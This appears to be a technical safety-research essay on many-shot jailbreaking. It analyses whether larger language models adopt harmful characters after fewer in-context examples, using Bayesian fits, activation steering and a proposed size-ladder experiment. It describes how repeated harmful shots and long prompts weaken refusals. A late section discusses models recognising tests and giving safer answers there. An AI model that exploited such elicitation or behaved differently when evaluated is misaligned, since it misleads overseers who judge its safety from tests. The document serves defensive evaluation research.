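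All the formulas were about equally accurate. The mean error, as a fraction of the average probability, ranged from 0.160 for the logistic curve to 0.168 for the simple power law, with three versions of the Bayesian formula in between. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. The Bayesian formula has the advantage that its parameters can be interpreted, while the logistic curve's cannot. But because the two were about equally accurate, these results give no reason to believe that interpretation.

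The averages combine tests with very different errors. On the personality questionnaires, the error of the main version of the Bayesian formula never exceeded 0.11. On harmful requests, it ranged from 0.19 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.21 for Gemma 2B, where the typical miss was larger than the average probability. *Stories in Space* (2026) points to a likely reason, which is that free-form texts vary enormously in how much evidence they contain. Yes/no questionnaires avoid much of this variation, so they are better suited to looking for a stable evidence rate.

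### Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training

Arora and colleagues concluded from fits to HarmBench and the three questionnaires that post-training made harmful behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B less likely at first, but no harder to learn from shots. Post-training had lowered the prior on harmful behaviour in all four, but with enough shots the harmful source still became the likely one.

The fitted values in their appendix make this conclusion less certain. In the table, the ceiling is P₊, the probability of a harmful answer that the fitted curve approaches as the number of shots grows. The questionnaires have a range of values in the table because the researchers fitted each trait together with its opposite.

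| Test | K, base | K, post-trained | Ceiling, base | Ceiling, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 | 85% | 39% |
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 61–62% | 99–100% |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 53–62% | 98–100% |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 61–63% | 99–100% |

If post-training had changed only the prior, efficiency (K) and the ceiling would be the same in both versions. Instead, efficiency fell by more than half on every questionnaire and more than doubled on harmful requests, and the ceilings changed too. The base model's ceiling on the questionnaires was about 60 per cent, little better than guessing between two answers, so it barely learned those characters, and its performance got worse in very long prompts. Post-training seems to have made the model better at following a questionnaire as well as less inclined to give the harmful answer.

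K is one of two factors in the evidence rate. The other depends on P₋, which the appendix doesn't report, so the lower K alone doesn't show that learning slowed. Suppose P₋ on the psychopathy questionnaire were 40 per cent in the base model and 2 per cent after post-training. The evidence rate would then have risen about fourfold, from 0.06 to 0.25. If P₋ were instead 10 per cent before and 20 per cent after, the rate would have fallen from 0.28 to 0.10. The published numbers are compatible with either case, so the comparison shows that the prior fell but not whether learning sped up or slowed down.

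### Moving the starting odds directly

Any method that only adds shots has to infer both the starting odds and the evidence rate from the same curve. Bigelow and colleagues used an established technique, *activation steering*, as a second way to push a model towards or away from a character. They recorded the model's internal activity on questions answered as the character would, and on the same kind of question answered the other way. They then subtracted the second set's average activity from the first's to get a direction in the model's internal state. Adding a multiple m of that direction while the model processes a prompt makes the character more likely, and subtracting it makes it less likely.

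They argue that steering changes the prior and leaves the evidence alone. The log-odds formula then gains one term:

log odds for the character = am − B + γN^(1−α)

Here a is the change in log odds per unit of steering. If the formula is right, steering can distinguish models that need the same number of shots. The table shows three of the earlier hypothetical models, all with α = 0.5, when steering moves the log odds by 3 in either direction.

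| Model | Shots needed, steered away | Shots needed, no steering | Shots needed, steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (B = 6, γ = 0.75) | 144 | 64 | 16 |
| Larger, less suppressed (B = 3, γ = 0.75) | 64 | 16 | 0 |
| Larger, learns faster (B = 6, γ = 1.5) | 36 | 16 | 4 |

Without steering, both larger models need 16 shots to reach even odds of adopting the character. When steered towards the character, the less suppressed model is at even odds with no shots, while the faster learner still needs four. When steered away, the less suppressed model needs nearly twice as many shots as the faster learner.

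Bigelow and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on five character datasets, with up to 128 shots at many steering strengths. Three datasets covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism. The other two covered moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning, which are not necessarily harmful but which post-training also makes less likely. The researchers fitted a, B, γ and α separately for each dataset. To check the formula, they repeatedly left out the results for a few neighbouring steering strengths, fitted the formula to the rest, and predicted the missing results.

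The predictions closely matched the observed crossover points, where the character becomes the more likely one, with a correlation of 0.97. The correlation was also 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B, and 0.91 for Qwen2.5 7B. The formula also worked on a task with reversed sentiment labels, where Llama needed many more shots. It worked somewhat less well on harmless traits, such as an interest in science, which models already tend to express.

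These correlations are good evidence that steering and shots combine roughly as the formula predicts. They are weaker evidence about the individual parameters, because most of the missing steering strengths lay between strengths used to fit the formula. Any smooth formula that fit the neighbouring results well would probably have predicted the missing ones well too.

Steering also moved the log odds of Llama 3.1 8B steadily only within a certain range, which was narrower for the two nihilism datasets. Beyond that range, the model's answers drifted towards 50 per cent regardless of the prompt. In Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. A deeply suppressed character might need so much steering that the model's behaviour breaks down, which would make B hardest to measure in the models with the most safety training.

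It is also uncertain what steering does inside a model. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) distinguishes an intervention that changes a state the model later uses from one that only biases later computation towards a certain output. A bias would be enough to measure B if it added the same amount to the log odds at every prompt length. The greater danger is that steering, which is active while the model processes the shots, changes how it processes them. Steering would then alter γ as well as B, and the two could again not be measured separately.

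The timing of steering matters for the same reason. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models a record of coin tosses and then used steering to change what they predicted next. When the researchers steered only at the end of the record, the predictions of two 8-billion-parameter models shifted, but sixteen more tosses removed most of the shift. Steering applied throughout behaved like the constant term in Bigelow and colleagues' formula. So an intervention that produces the right answer with no further evidence may not act as a lasting change in the prior, and the only way to find out is to add evidence.

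### Different parameters, nearly the same curve

Without steering, B and γ are hard to recover from a curve, even if the formula is exactly right. The next table gives the probability of the harmful answer for three hypothetical models, with α values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.25 from top to bottom.

| B | γ | No shots | 4 shots | 16 shots | 32 shots | 64 shots | 128 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
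| 10 | 2.87 | 0.005% | 0.4% | 3% | 13% | 50% | 91% |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.25% | 1.1% | 5% | 15% | 50% | 92% |
| 4 | 0.18 | 1.8% | 2.9% | 7% | 17% | 50% | 94% |

The probabilities never differ by more than about four percentage points, so the three curves would nearly coincide on an ordinary graph. But the starting odds against the character are about 400 times higher in the top row than in the bottom row, and γ is 16 times higher. With a small amount of noise, a researcher could mistake a lightly suppressed model that learns slowly for a deeply suppressed one that learns quickly.

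The models are easy to tell apart at the start of the curve, but only on a logarithmic scale, so the choice of error measure matters. Arora and colleagues measured errors on raw probabilities, where the difference between 0.005 and 0.25 per cent barely affects the result. Bigelow and colleagues used a measure that penalises such differences more, but a mismatch at a very low probability still adds little to the total error. Both methods therefore best describe the part of the curve where the character is already fairly likely, which is the part least informative about suppression.

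A researcher could avoid fitting B by measuring the log odds with no shots and subtracting them from the log odds after N shots, as *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* does with scientific evidence. This works well if the first measurement is reliable. It may be unreliable for a harmful character, because a post-trained model that has seen no examples may not start its reply with "Yes" or "No". In that case, the first shot teaches the model the answer format as well as something about the character, and subtraction counts both as evidence.

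Extra parameters make the problem worse. Arora and colleagues tested two versions of their formula on their artificial data, one with 31 free parameters and one with 16. When they fitted whole curves, the larger version was slightly more accurate, with an error of 0.027 against 0.028. When they fitted only the first 5 per cent of each curve and predicted the rest, the larger version's error was 0.182, against 0.049 for the smaller one. Most of the additional parameters were probabilities like P₋, which researchers cannot observe directly. Arora and colleagues describe them as "susceptible to overfitting".

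Equally good fits can also come from incompatible assumptions. Both groups studied the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B on the psychopathy questionnaire. Arora and colleagues assumed that every shot adds the same amount of evidence, and their average error was about 1.5 per cent of the mean probability. Bigelow and colleagues assumed that later shots add less, and their formula was also very accurate. Both formulas capture the number of shots at which the character takes over. How much of that number is due to the prior depends on which assumption about later shots is right, and the fits don't show which one is.

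A good fit also doesn't show that a model is weighing evidence for a character. Kowalyshyn and colleagues used the same kind of formula for Llama's predictions on a random walk, then examined the model's internal activity. They concluded that the model was probably doing two things at once, inferring the hidden layout and copying transitions it had seen. An improvement in either one alone would raise γ, so we couldn't tell from a higher γ in a larger model which kind of learning had improved.

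Fitting an evidence rate may still be possible. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) describes a controlled task in which the researchers could calculate the true rate because they set how often an example identified the task. Trained models had lower errors in conditions with higher rates, and the conditions ranked in almost exactly the expected order. Those examples added evidence at a constant rate and the models had no safety training, so the result shows that the approach works in a simple case, but not that it works for a suppressed character.

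### Safety training may change the evidence too

The Bayesian formula raises a more fundamental problem than noisy fits. A harmful answer can be rare because the harmful character is rare, or because the default assistant almost never gives such an answer. Safety training could produce either change, and the two look alike in ordinary behaviour. But the first increases the number of shots needed, while the second reduces it.

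Suppose the character has a prior of 1 in 1,000 and always gives the harmful answer, the assistant gives it 5 per cent of the time, and K is 0.1. With no shots, the model gives the harmful answer about 5.1 per cent of the time, and the character becomes the more likely source after about 23 shots. Safety training then reduces the assistant's rate to 0.5 per cent without affecting the character. The model's rate with no shots falls more than eightfold, to about 0.6 per cent, but the character now becomes the more likely source after about 13 shots.

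A callous answer is stronger evidence that someone other than the assistant is speaking when the assistant rarely gives such answers. Training that makes the assistant more consistent would therefore raise the evidence rate, even if the model had become no better at learning from context in general. If training had instead reduced the character's prior tenfold, the number of shots needed would have risen from 23 to about 31.

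This makes the two explanations harder to separate. Larger models might need fewer shots because their default assistant is more consistent, so each departure from it counts for more. Under the definitions used so far, that is faster learning, because γ is higher. But it would come from safety training, and it would not appear on harmless tasks unrelated to the assistant's character.

Bigelow and colleagues' formula cannot represent this difference because it equates the probability of the harmful answer with the probability of the character. Two earlier results are tentative evidence that the effect is real. Wolf and colleagues estimated higher distinguishability after post-training, and Anil and colleagues found unchanged slopes, which in the log-odds formula would require γ to rise along with B. Neither result is conclusive, because the first relied on stand-ins for the harmful source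 and the second relied on whole written replies.

Preference training such as DPO complicates the measurement further. In Arora and colleagues' experiments on artificial data, the formulas fit poorly after heavy DPO, which suggests that the training had changed the shape of the curve in a way that none of them captures. Even small amounts of DPO could suppress the unwanted sources so thoroughly that no prompt in the tests brought them back.

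If DPO had only lowered the prior, a long enough prompt should have reversed the effect. The tested prompts may have been too short, but DPO also damaged the models' knowledge of the sources, which changed the per-example probabilities rather than the prior. Supervised fine-tuning made the fits worse too, though their error was lower to begin with. Developers train real assistants with a mixture of these methods, so the training probably affects more than B.

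### Is in-context learning Bayesian at all?

Priors and evidence rates come from a theory of rational belief. If models don't update their beliefs even approximately by Bayes' rule, B and γ may still summarise a curve, but they would not measure two separate properties of the model.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this with a requirement called the *martingale property*. Suppose a model has seen 50 coin tosses and predicts the next one. If it first generates 25 more tosses itself, its prediction should stay the same on average, because the generated tosses contain no new information about the coin. If the average prediction changes, the model is treating its own generated tosses as evidence.

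Most of the six models passed the coin-toss tests when they had generated only 25 tosses, but failures were more frequent with 100. GPT-4 failed some tests even with 25. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed a simple task about symptoms and disease written in ordinary language. Falck and colleagues also found that as Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 saw more data, their uncertainty shrank more slowly than Bayes' rule requires.

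They suggest that instruction tuning, a form of post-training, may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on coin tosses than the largest GPT-3. That would be another sign that post-training changes how models use evidence. These models are old, but newer work is consistent with this. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update their beliefs in context.

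These failures matter less for fitted curves than they seem to. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that models are not exactly Bayesian, since the order of the examples affects their predictions when it shouldn't, but argues that they can still be close to Bayesian on average. Bigelow and colleagues fitted their curves to averages, taking the mean over 100 randomly chosen sequences of examples for each number of shots. This should cancel much of the effect of order.

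Balcells (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models text from hidden Markov models, the kind of random process that Arora and colleagues used. An ideal Bayesian reader of such text would track the probability of each hidden state. Balcells could recover these probabilities quite accurately from the models' internal activity, and altering that activity changed the models' predictions accordingly. So models can do something close to Bayesian inference, at least when the text comes from a simple source.

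A bigger worry for comparisons of model size is that how strongly evidence affects a model depends on the form of the evidence. Li and colleagues gave nine models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, either a list of 64 coin tosses or a summary of the same tosses. They then measured how many new tosses would carry the same weight as the resulting belief. For an ideal Bayesian reasoner, the number is 64 in both cases. For the models, it ranged from 20 to 53 with the list and from 9 to 151 with the summary, and the largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

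Prompt layout also mattered. Llama 3.1 8B's answers changed when sixteen new tosses appeared on their own line, but not when the same tosses continued the original line. When three of the models reasoned step by step and wrote down the counts, the differences between list and summary almost disappeared.

The coin results involve no character for safety training to suppress, so they don't show how models weigh harmful shots. They do suggest that γ depends on the test as well as the model. If two models respond differently to the layout of a questionnaire, a difference in their fitted evidence rates might partly reflect the layout. Comparing sizes within one family, with identical prompts, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because Li and colleagues found that the effect of form changed with size.

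### No size ladder of real models

No study has yet reported both suppression and learning speed for real language models of different sizes. Arora and colleagues fitted both for a range of toy models, the largest with 114 million parameters. The larger models needed more fine-tuning before their priors shifted, which fits the suppression explanation. Before any fine-tuning, learning efficiency rose as the examples got longer, especially in the larger models, which fits the learning-speed explanation.

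They also fitted the formula to post-trained Llama models with 1, 3, 8 and 405 billion parameters, but published the efficiency coefficients and ceilings only for the 8-billion-parameter model and its base version. Size is also not the only difference between the four models, since the two smallest belong to a later release, Llama 3.2.

Bigelow and colleagues came closest to measuring the two separately. Their main experiments used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, but in an appendix they applied the same method to Llama 3.1 70B, and the formula predicted its behaviour just as well, with a correlation of 0.98. They therefore had estimates of B and γ for two sizes of one family, but the paper reports the accuracy of the predictions, not the fitted values. It describes in-context learning in the 70-billion-parameter model as "substantially faster" because the model needed fewer examples,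 which a lower B would also explain.

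## A study that would separate the explanations

Researchers could separate the explanations by using the same yes/no questionnaires to measure how easily a harmful character returns in models of many sizes, before and after the same post-training.

### A size ladder and a measured dose

The study needs a *size ladder*, a set of models from one family that differ in size and as little else as possible. Researchers would test both the base model and a post-trained version at each size. If they tested only the post-trained version, a larger model whose pretraining made the character more probable would look like one with weak safety training.

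The researchers should post-train every base model themselves, using the same examples and settings, because developers may train each size of their own releases differently. They should also test each model at several points in this training. Canale tested models after 0, 32, 64 and more examples. If the researchers tested only once, they might pick a point at which training had shifted the small model but not yet the large one, as could easily have happened in the artificial experiment by Arora and colleagues. Testing at several points would show whether larger models lag throughout or only briefly.

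The study need not take much compute. Canale's main set of 67 training runs, on models with up to 72 billion parameters, took 68 GPU hours. The new study would have to train models for longer, because Canale stopped training when risky answers fell to 5 per cent, and the new study is about much rarer risky answers.

What a model learns from the same examples may depend on its size. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) added identical facts to the training of Pythia and OLMo 2 models of different sizes, and the larger models generalised less from them, perhaps because they could memorise each fact separately. A larger model might likewise learn to reject the statements in its safety training without learning to reject the harmful character. The test should therefore use statements that were not in the safety training.

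Base models also need some preparation. The Llama 3.1 8B base model barely learned the harmful characters from the questionnaire, even with many examples, so a measure of how many examples it needs would mean little. Researchers could train every base model briefly on harmless yes/no questions and treat the result as the version with no safety training. They should also test the untouched base model to see what this preparation changed.

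### Controls for learning speed and length

If larger models learn everything faster, they should also need fewer examples to adopt a harmless character that is as unlikely as the harmful one. The questionnaires that Bigelow and colleagues used include some on interest in science and music. Scoring the opposite answers would give a character with no interest in music. Models rarely express such a character, but there is no reason for safety training to suppress it.

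The researchers could also train the models to be enthusiastic about music, using the same method and amounts of training, to suppress a harmless character. If this training also had less effect on larger models, the cause would be something about fine-tuning in general, not about harm.

A task with flipped labels, such as marking positive reviews "negative", measures how fast a model learns from context without asking it to adopt a character. But small models may learn this task too slowly for it to be useful, since even Llama 3.1 8B needed many more shots for it than for characters. The study should therefore include a version with meaningless labels and record how far each shot moves the log odds, even if the model never reaches 50 per cent.

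Adding examples also makes a prompt longer, and length alone can weaken refusals. Every prompt should therefore be the same length, with filler text in place of missing examples. The filler should come before the examples, because Dai and Patel found that examples have more influence when they are close to the final question.

Ordinary helpful dialogues would make poor filler because they count as evidence for the default assistant. Dai and Patel estimate that adding 63 of them cut the odds of harmful compliance by slightly more than half in Llama and Gemma. Plain prose is better, but it can affect models of different sizes differently. Kukreja and colleagues found that an irrelevant text containing a wrong answer raised that answer's score by 2.09 in the smallest Pythia model they tested and by 2.72 in the largest. The filler should therefore not contain the words "Yes" or "No", and the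 researchers should measure its effect at each size with no shots.

### Measuring and equalising the starting odds

The probability of the harmful answer with no examples of the character in the prompt is the most direct measure of suppression, but only if the model already follows the answer format. Starting every prompt with a few factual questions, half answered "Yes" and half "No", would establish the format without giving any information about the character.

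As a second test, the researchers would use activation steering to make the harmful answer equally probable with no shots in models of every size, then count again how many shots each model needs. In the earlier example, the less suppressed model would now need 64 shots instead of 16, the same as the small model, while the faster learner would still need only 16.

The researchers should adjust the strength of steering for each model size so that its effect is the same across sizes. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) reports that the same method has less effect in larger models. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports the opposite in Pythia models, where the average effect grew about 3.4-fold between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters.

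Post-training also changes the effect of steering. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) tested steering for honesty and found that the base version of OLMo 3 7B did not respond at all, and that later stages of ordinary post-training made the model harder to steer. But in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) steered OLMo 3 models towards treating a prompt as a test, and the effect grew with each stage of post-training. Researchers therefore need to calibrate steering separately for every version of every model, and it may not work in base models at all.

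### What each explanation predicts

The table shows how a larger model should compare with a smaller one after the same amount of post-training, if only one factor changes with size. It assumes that the character is equally unlikely under both base models. The last column covers the possibility that long prompts disrupt safety training more in larger models.

| Measurement | Larger models learn faster | Safety training suppresses less | Long prompts disrupt more |
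|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of harmful answer in a short prompt, no shots | Same | Higher | Same |
| Probability after filler alone | Same as in the short prompt | Same as in the short prompt | Higher than in the short prompt |
| Shots needed by the base model | Fewer | Same | Same |
| Shots needed after post-training | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer |
| Ratio of shots needed after post-training to before | Same | Lower | Lower |
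| Shots needed for an unsuppressed harmless character | Fewer | Same | Same |
| Shots needed for flipped or meaningless labels | Fewer | Same | Same |
| Shots needed after steering to equal odds, all prompts equally long | Fewer | Same | Same |

Earlier studies measured the number of shots needed after post-training, which is the only row where all three explanations predict the same result. The effect of length and weak suppression predict similar ratios, but the two measurements without shots distinguish them.

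### The ratio test

The most useful comparison is between the elicitation cost of each post-trained model and that of its own base model. In the log-odds formula, dividing one by the other cancels the evidence rate, γ:

N* after ÷ N* before = (B after ÷ B before)^(1/(1−α))

A model that learns twice as fast needs fewer shots both before and after post-training, so its ratio stays the same. The next table gives an example with α = 0.5 and B = 2 in every base model, so the harmful answer has a probability of about 12 per cent before any shots or safety training.

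| Model | γ | B after post-training | N* before | N* after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.75 | 6 | 7.1 | 64 | 9 |
| Larger, only learns faster | 1.5 | 6 | 1.8 | 16 | 9 |
| Larger, only less suppressed | 0.75 | 3 | 7.1 | 16 | 2.25 |
| Larger, some of both | 1.06 | 4.24 | 3.6 | 16 | 4.5 |

All three larger models need 16 shots after post-training, but their ratios differ. The ratio also shows how much each cause contributes. In the last row, the larger base model needs half as many shots as the small base model and the ratio is also half as large, which together account for the fourfold fall from 64 shots to 16.

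If post-training only pushes the probabilities of all a model's answers closer to 0 or 1, the ratio stays the same, although the probability with no shots changes. For example, if post-training doubled every log odds in the small model, the harmful answer's probability with no shots would fall from 0.25 per cent to 0.0006 per cent, but the ratio would still be 9.

The ratio does depend on the base models. Suppose post-training adds 4 to B in both models, but the larger base model starts at B = 4 instead of 2. The larger model's ratio would be 4, not 9, even though post-training suppressed the character equally in both. Researchers can correct for this by measuring B in the base model, where the harmful answer is common enough to make this easy. From that value and the number of shots the base model needs, they can calculate γ, and then B after post-training.

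The choice of character matters for the same reason. Canale's Qwen2.5 base models gave risky answers 37 to 48 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a B of only about 0.5 to 0.1. If post-training raised B to 6, the ratio would be 144 for a starting B of 0.5 and 3,600 for a starting B of 0.1. A character to which base models already assign a fairly low probability would give much steadier results.

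### Checking the assumptions

The ratio test assumes that post-training leaves γ and α unchanged, and that α is the same at every model size. If post-training changes γ differently in larger models than in smaller ones, the test can lead to the wrong explanation.

Suppose the larger base model has the small model's γ of 0.75, and post-training raises B to 6 but also doubles γ, perhaps because a more consistent assistant makes each callous answer more surprising. The model would need 7.1 shots before post-training and 16 after. The ratio would be 2.25, which would wrongly suggest that safety training suppressed the character less than in the small model. The test could also miss a real difference. If the larger base model has a γ of 1.5, and post-training halves it while raising B only to 3, the ratio would be 9. The test would then show no difference in suppression, even though B was only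 half as high as in the small model.

There are good reasons to think that post-training changes how models learn from context:

- In *Spectrum Tuning* (2025), instruction-tuned models adapted less well than their base models on tasks that depended heavily on the examples in the prompt.
- *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) tested how often models follow a prompt that contradicts what they already know. Base models usually followed it at least as often as instruction-tuned ones, but Qwen3 8B was an exception.
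- *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) found that further training with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability to follow flipped labels, which instruction tuning had weakened.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer's *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) suggests how safety training in particular might lower γ. They fine-tuned models towards one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism over collectivism, and then told them to answer from the other side. The models got worse at this as training continued, and in most failures they also could not tell which answer matched the requested view. If safety training similarly made it harder to recognise a psychopathic answer, the model would learn less from each shot. The study should therefore ask each model, after every dose, which of two answers a psychopath would give.

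Comparing the gains between shot counts checks γ and α directly. With α = 0.5, going from 4 shots to 16 should add 2γ to the log odds, or 1.5 in the small model, both before and after post-training. Going from 16 to 64 should add twice as much. If α were 0.25, the second gain would be about 2.8 times the first. These comparisons don't use the zero-shot measurement, so problems with the answer format affect them less.

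If α differs between model sizes, the researchers can raise each ratio to the power 1 − α, which gives B after post-training divided by B before. A larger model with α = 0.25 and otherwise the same values as the small one would have a ratio of 4.3 instead of 9, but the corrected value would be 3 for both models.

The doses provide another check, because if γ is constant, B divided by the square root of N* should stay the same as training continues. In the small model, doses that raised B to 3, 4 and 6 should raise N* to 16, 28 and 64 shots. If the ratio drifted, post-training would have changed more than the starting odds. If post-training had merely made all answers more extreme, harmless characters should show the same drift.

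The training recipe should contain only short conversations. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, including many-shot prompts that ended with a safe reply. After that, the probability of a harmful answer rose much more slowly as shots were added, and on some tests it fell slightly. In the log-odds formula, a higher B could delay the rise but not reverse it, so this kind of training probably changes how the model uses the shots and belongs in a separate part of the study.

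The study should also test DPO separately, because heavy DPO distorted the learning curves in Arora and colleagues' experiments. Supervised fine-tuning is the safer choice for the main comparison, even though commercial developers use both.

### Which public models would serve

Canale recommends at least five sizes that span a hundredfold range, with the same data and training recipe. No public family is ideal.

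Pythia's pretraining comes closest to what the study needs, because its models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same text in the same order. Pythia has no official instruction-tuned versions, so *Steerable by Design* (2026) had to use a fine-tuned version of Pythia 2.8B, but this matters little here because the researchers would do their own post-training. A bigger problem is that Pythia models accept only about 2,000 tokens, too few for 128 questions and answers. The smallest models may also not understand the questionnaire. Each model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is over 4,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest but only 25 for the largest. This difference could affect how firmly each model retains what it learned.

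Qwen2.5 is the best choice for the main experiment. It has base models in seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and they can handle long prompts. However, the sizes also differ in architecture and pretraining settings, so a trend might not be due to size alone. The official post-trained versions add further differences, but they are still worth testing because a trend that appeared only in them would suggest that the developer's post-training recipes caused it.

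OLMo 3 has only two main sizes, 7 and 32 billion parameters, which is too few to establish a trend. But versions from each stage of its post-training are public, so researchers can check whether γ and α change from one stage to the next. They can also search its public training data for the test questions.

The number of sizes also limits how small an effect the study could detect. Under Canale's formula for the precision of a trend across model sizes, a fourfold fall in the number of shots between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models would be statistically clear only if results at individual sizes typically strayed from the trend by a factor of at most about 1.6. Detecting changes in the ratio would require more precise measurements, because each ratio combines two shot counts. The study could reasonably start by averaging over 100 random sequences of examples for each number of shots,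 as Bigelow and colleagues did.

A result that appeared in both Pythia and Qwen2.5 would be much more convincing than a result from either alone, since the two families have different weaknesses.

### If larger models recognise the test

A model that recognises a personality test may give safer answers than it would elsewhere. If larger models do this more, their harmful characters might seem more deeply suppressed than they are, which would hide a weakness in the models' safety training. Recognising a test could also affect the evidence rate, because a long run of callous answers might make the prompt look like a test.

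It is unclear whether larger models are better at recognising tests. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, found that the difference in models' internal activity between test prompts and ordinary ones grew with model size across 15 models from four families. However, they left Qwen out of the main analysis because it didn't follow the pattern. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, used more sizes per family and found no steady rise. The table gives Manek's scores for how well internal activity separates the two kinds of prompt, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

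| Family | Scores, from smallest model to largest |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B) | 0.71, 0.79, 0.79, 0.69, 0.75, 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 (2B, 9B, 27B) | 0.76, 0.66, 0.59 |

This is mildly reassuring for a study of Qwen2.5, because test recognition that doesn't rise with model size is unlikely to produce a steady trend in the number of examples needed. But test recognition could still distort the comparison between base and post-trained models. Heidari and colleagues found that OLMo 3 base models already distinguished tests from ordinary prompts, and did so more clearly after supervised fine-tuning.

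Asking models whether they noticed the test would not solve the problem. In Heidari and colleagues' experiments, at least 93.9 per cent of each model's replies showed no sign that it had recognised a test. What a model wrote was also only weakly related to its internal activity, and a one-word answer reveals even less than a full reply.

A better study would vary how much the prompt looks like a test. Researchers could write new statements for each trait, because the existing questionnaire has been public since 2022 and may be in the training data. They could present the new statements in an explicit evaluation, an ordinary conversation and an interview in a story, and count the examples each model needs in each setting. If the size trend were similar in all three, recognition of the test would be an unlikely explanation. If the trend appeared only in the explicit evaluation, the study would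 have measured how models respond to tests.

The study should keep the results for each setting separate. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that models can interpret a test in several ways, with different effects on their behaviour, so a single overall rate of test recognition can be misleading.

Manek also describes checking for memorised questions by giving a model the first 60 per cent of a question and measuring how closely it reproduces the rest. A model that completes the old questions but not the new ones was probably trained on the questionnaire.

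### What each verdict would change

If safety training suppresses harmful characters less in larger models, developers should give those models more of it, and the dose curves would show how much more. Developers should also set their targets in log odds rather than counts of harmful replies. They could then compare models before release by measuring probabilities with no shots, which takes little compute. However, Dierking and colleagues' results suggest that more safety training might make a model worse at understanding the views it has learned to avoid, and so less helpful to someone writing a convincing villain or trying to recognise manipulation.

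If larger models learn faster from context, more of the same training would soon become impractical. Suppose a developer wants the harmful character to remain the less likely one for 256 shots, with α = 0.5. B would have to be at least 12 if γ = 0.75 and at least 24 if γ = 1.5. Those values correspond to odds against the harmful answer of about 160,000 to 1 and 26 billion to 1. Developers would probably need training that instead changes how a model responds to long runs of harmful examples.

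Ackerman and Panickssery's results suggest that such training need not damage useful learning. Their model could still learn a number task from examples and refused fewer harmless requests than before. But they tested only one model with 8 billion parameters, on prompts no longer than those in its training. Developers would need to repeat the tests on larger models, using prompts of the maximum length those models accept. They could also measure γ in the base model to estimate how much protection the finished model is likely to need.

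If both causes contribute, the ratio test would show which matters more, and so whether developers should focus more on ordinary safety training or on long prompts. If long prompts themselves disrupt safety training more in larger models, developers should add long, harmless documents to their standard refusal tests and train models to refuse harmful requests at the end of them.

The trend might also disappear once every model has the same post-training. The differences between released models would then come mostly from how their developers post-trained them, and a developer could not assume that a small model was safer or that test results for one size applied to the others.
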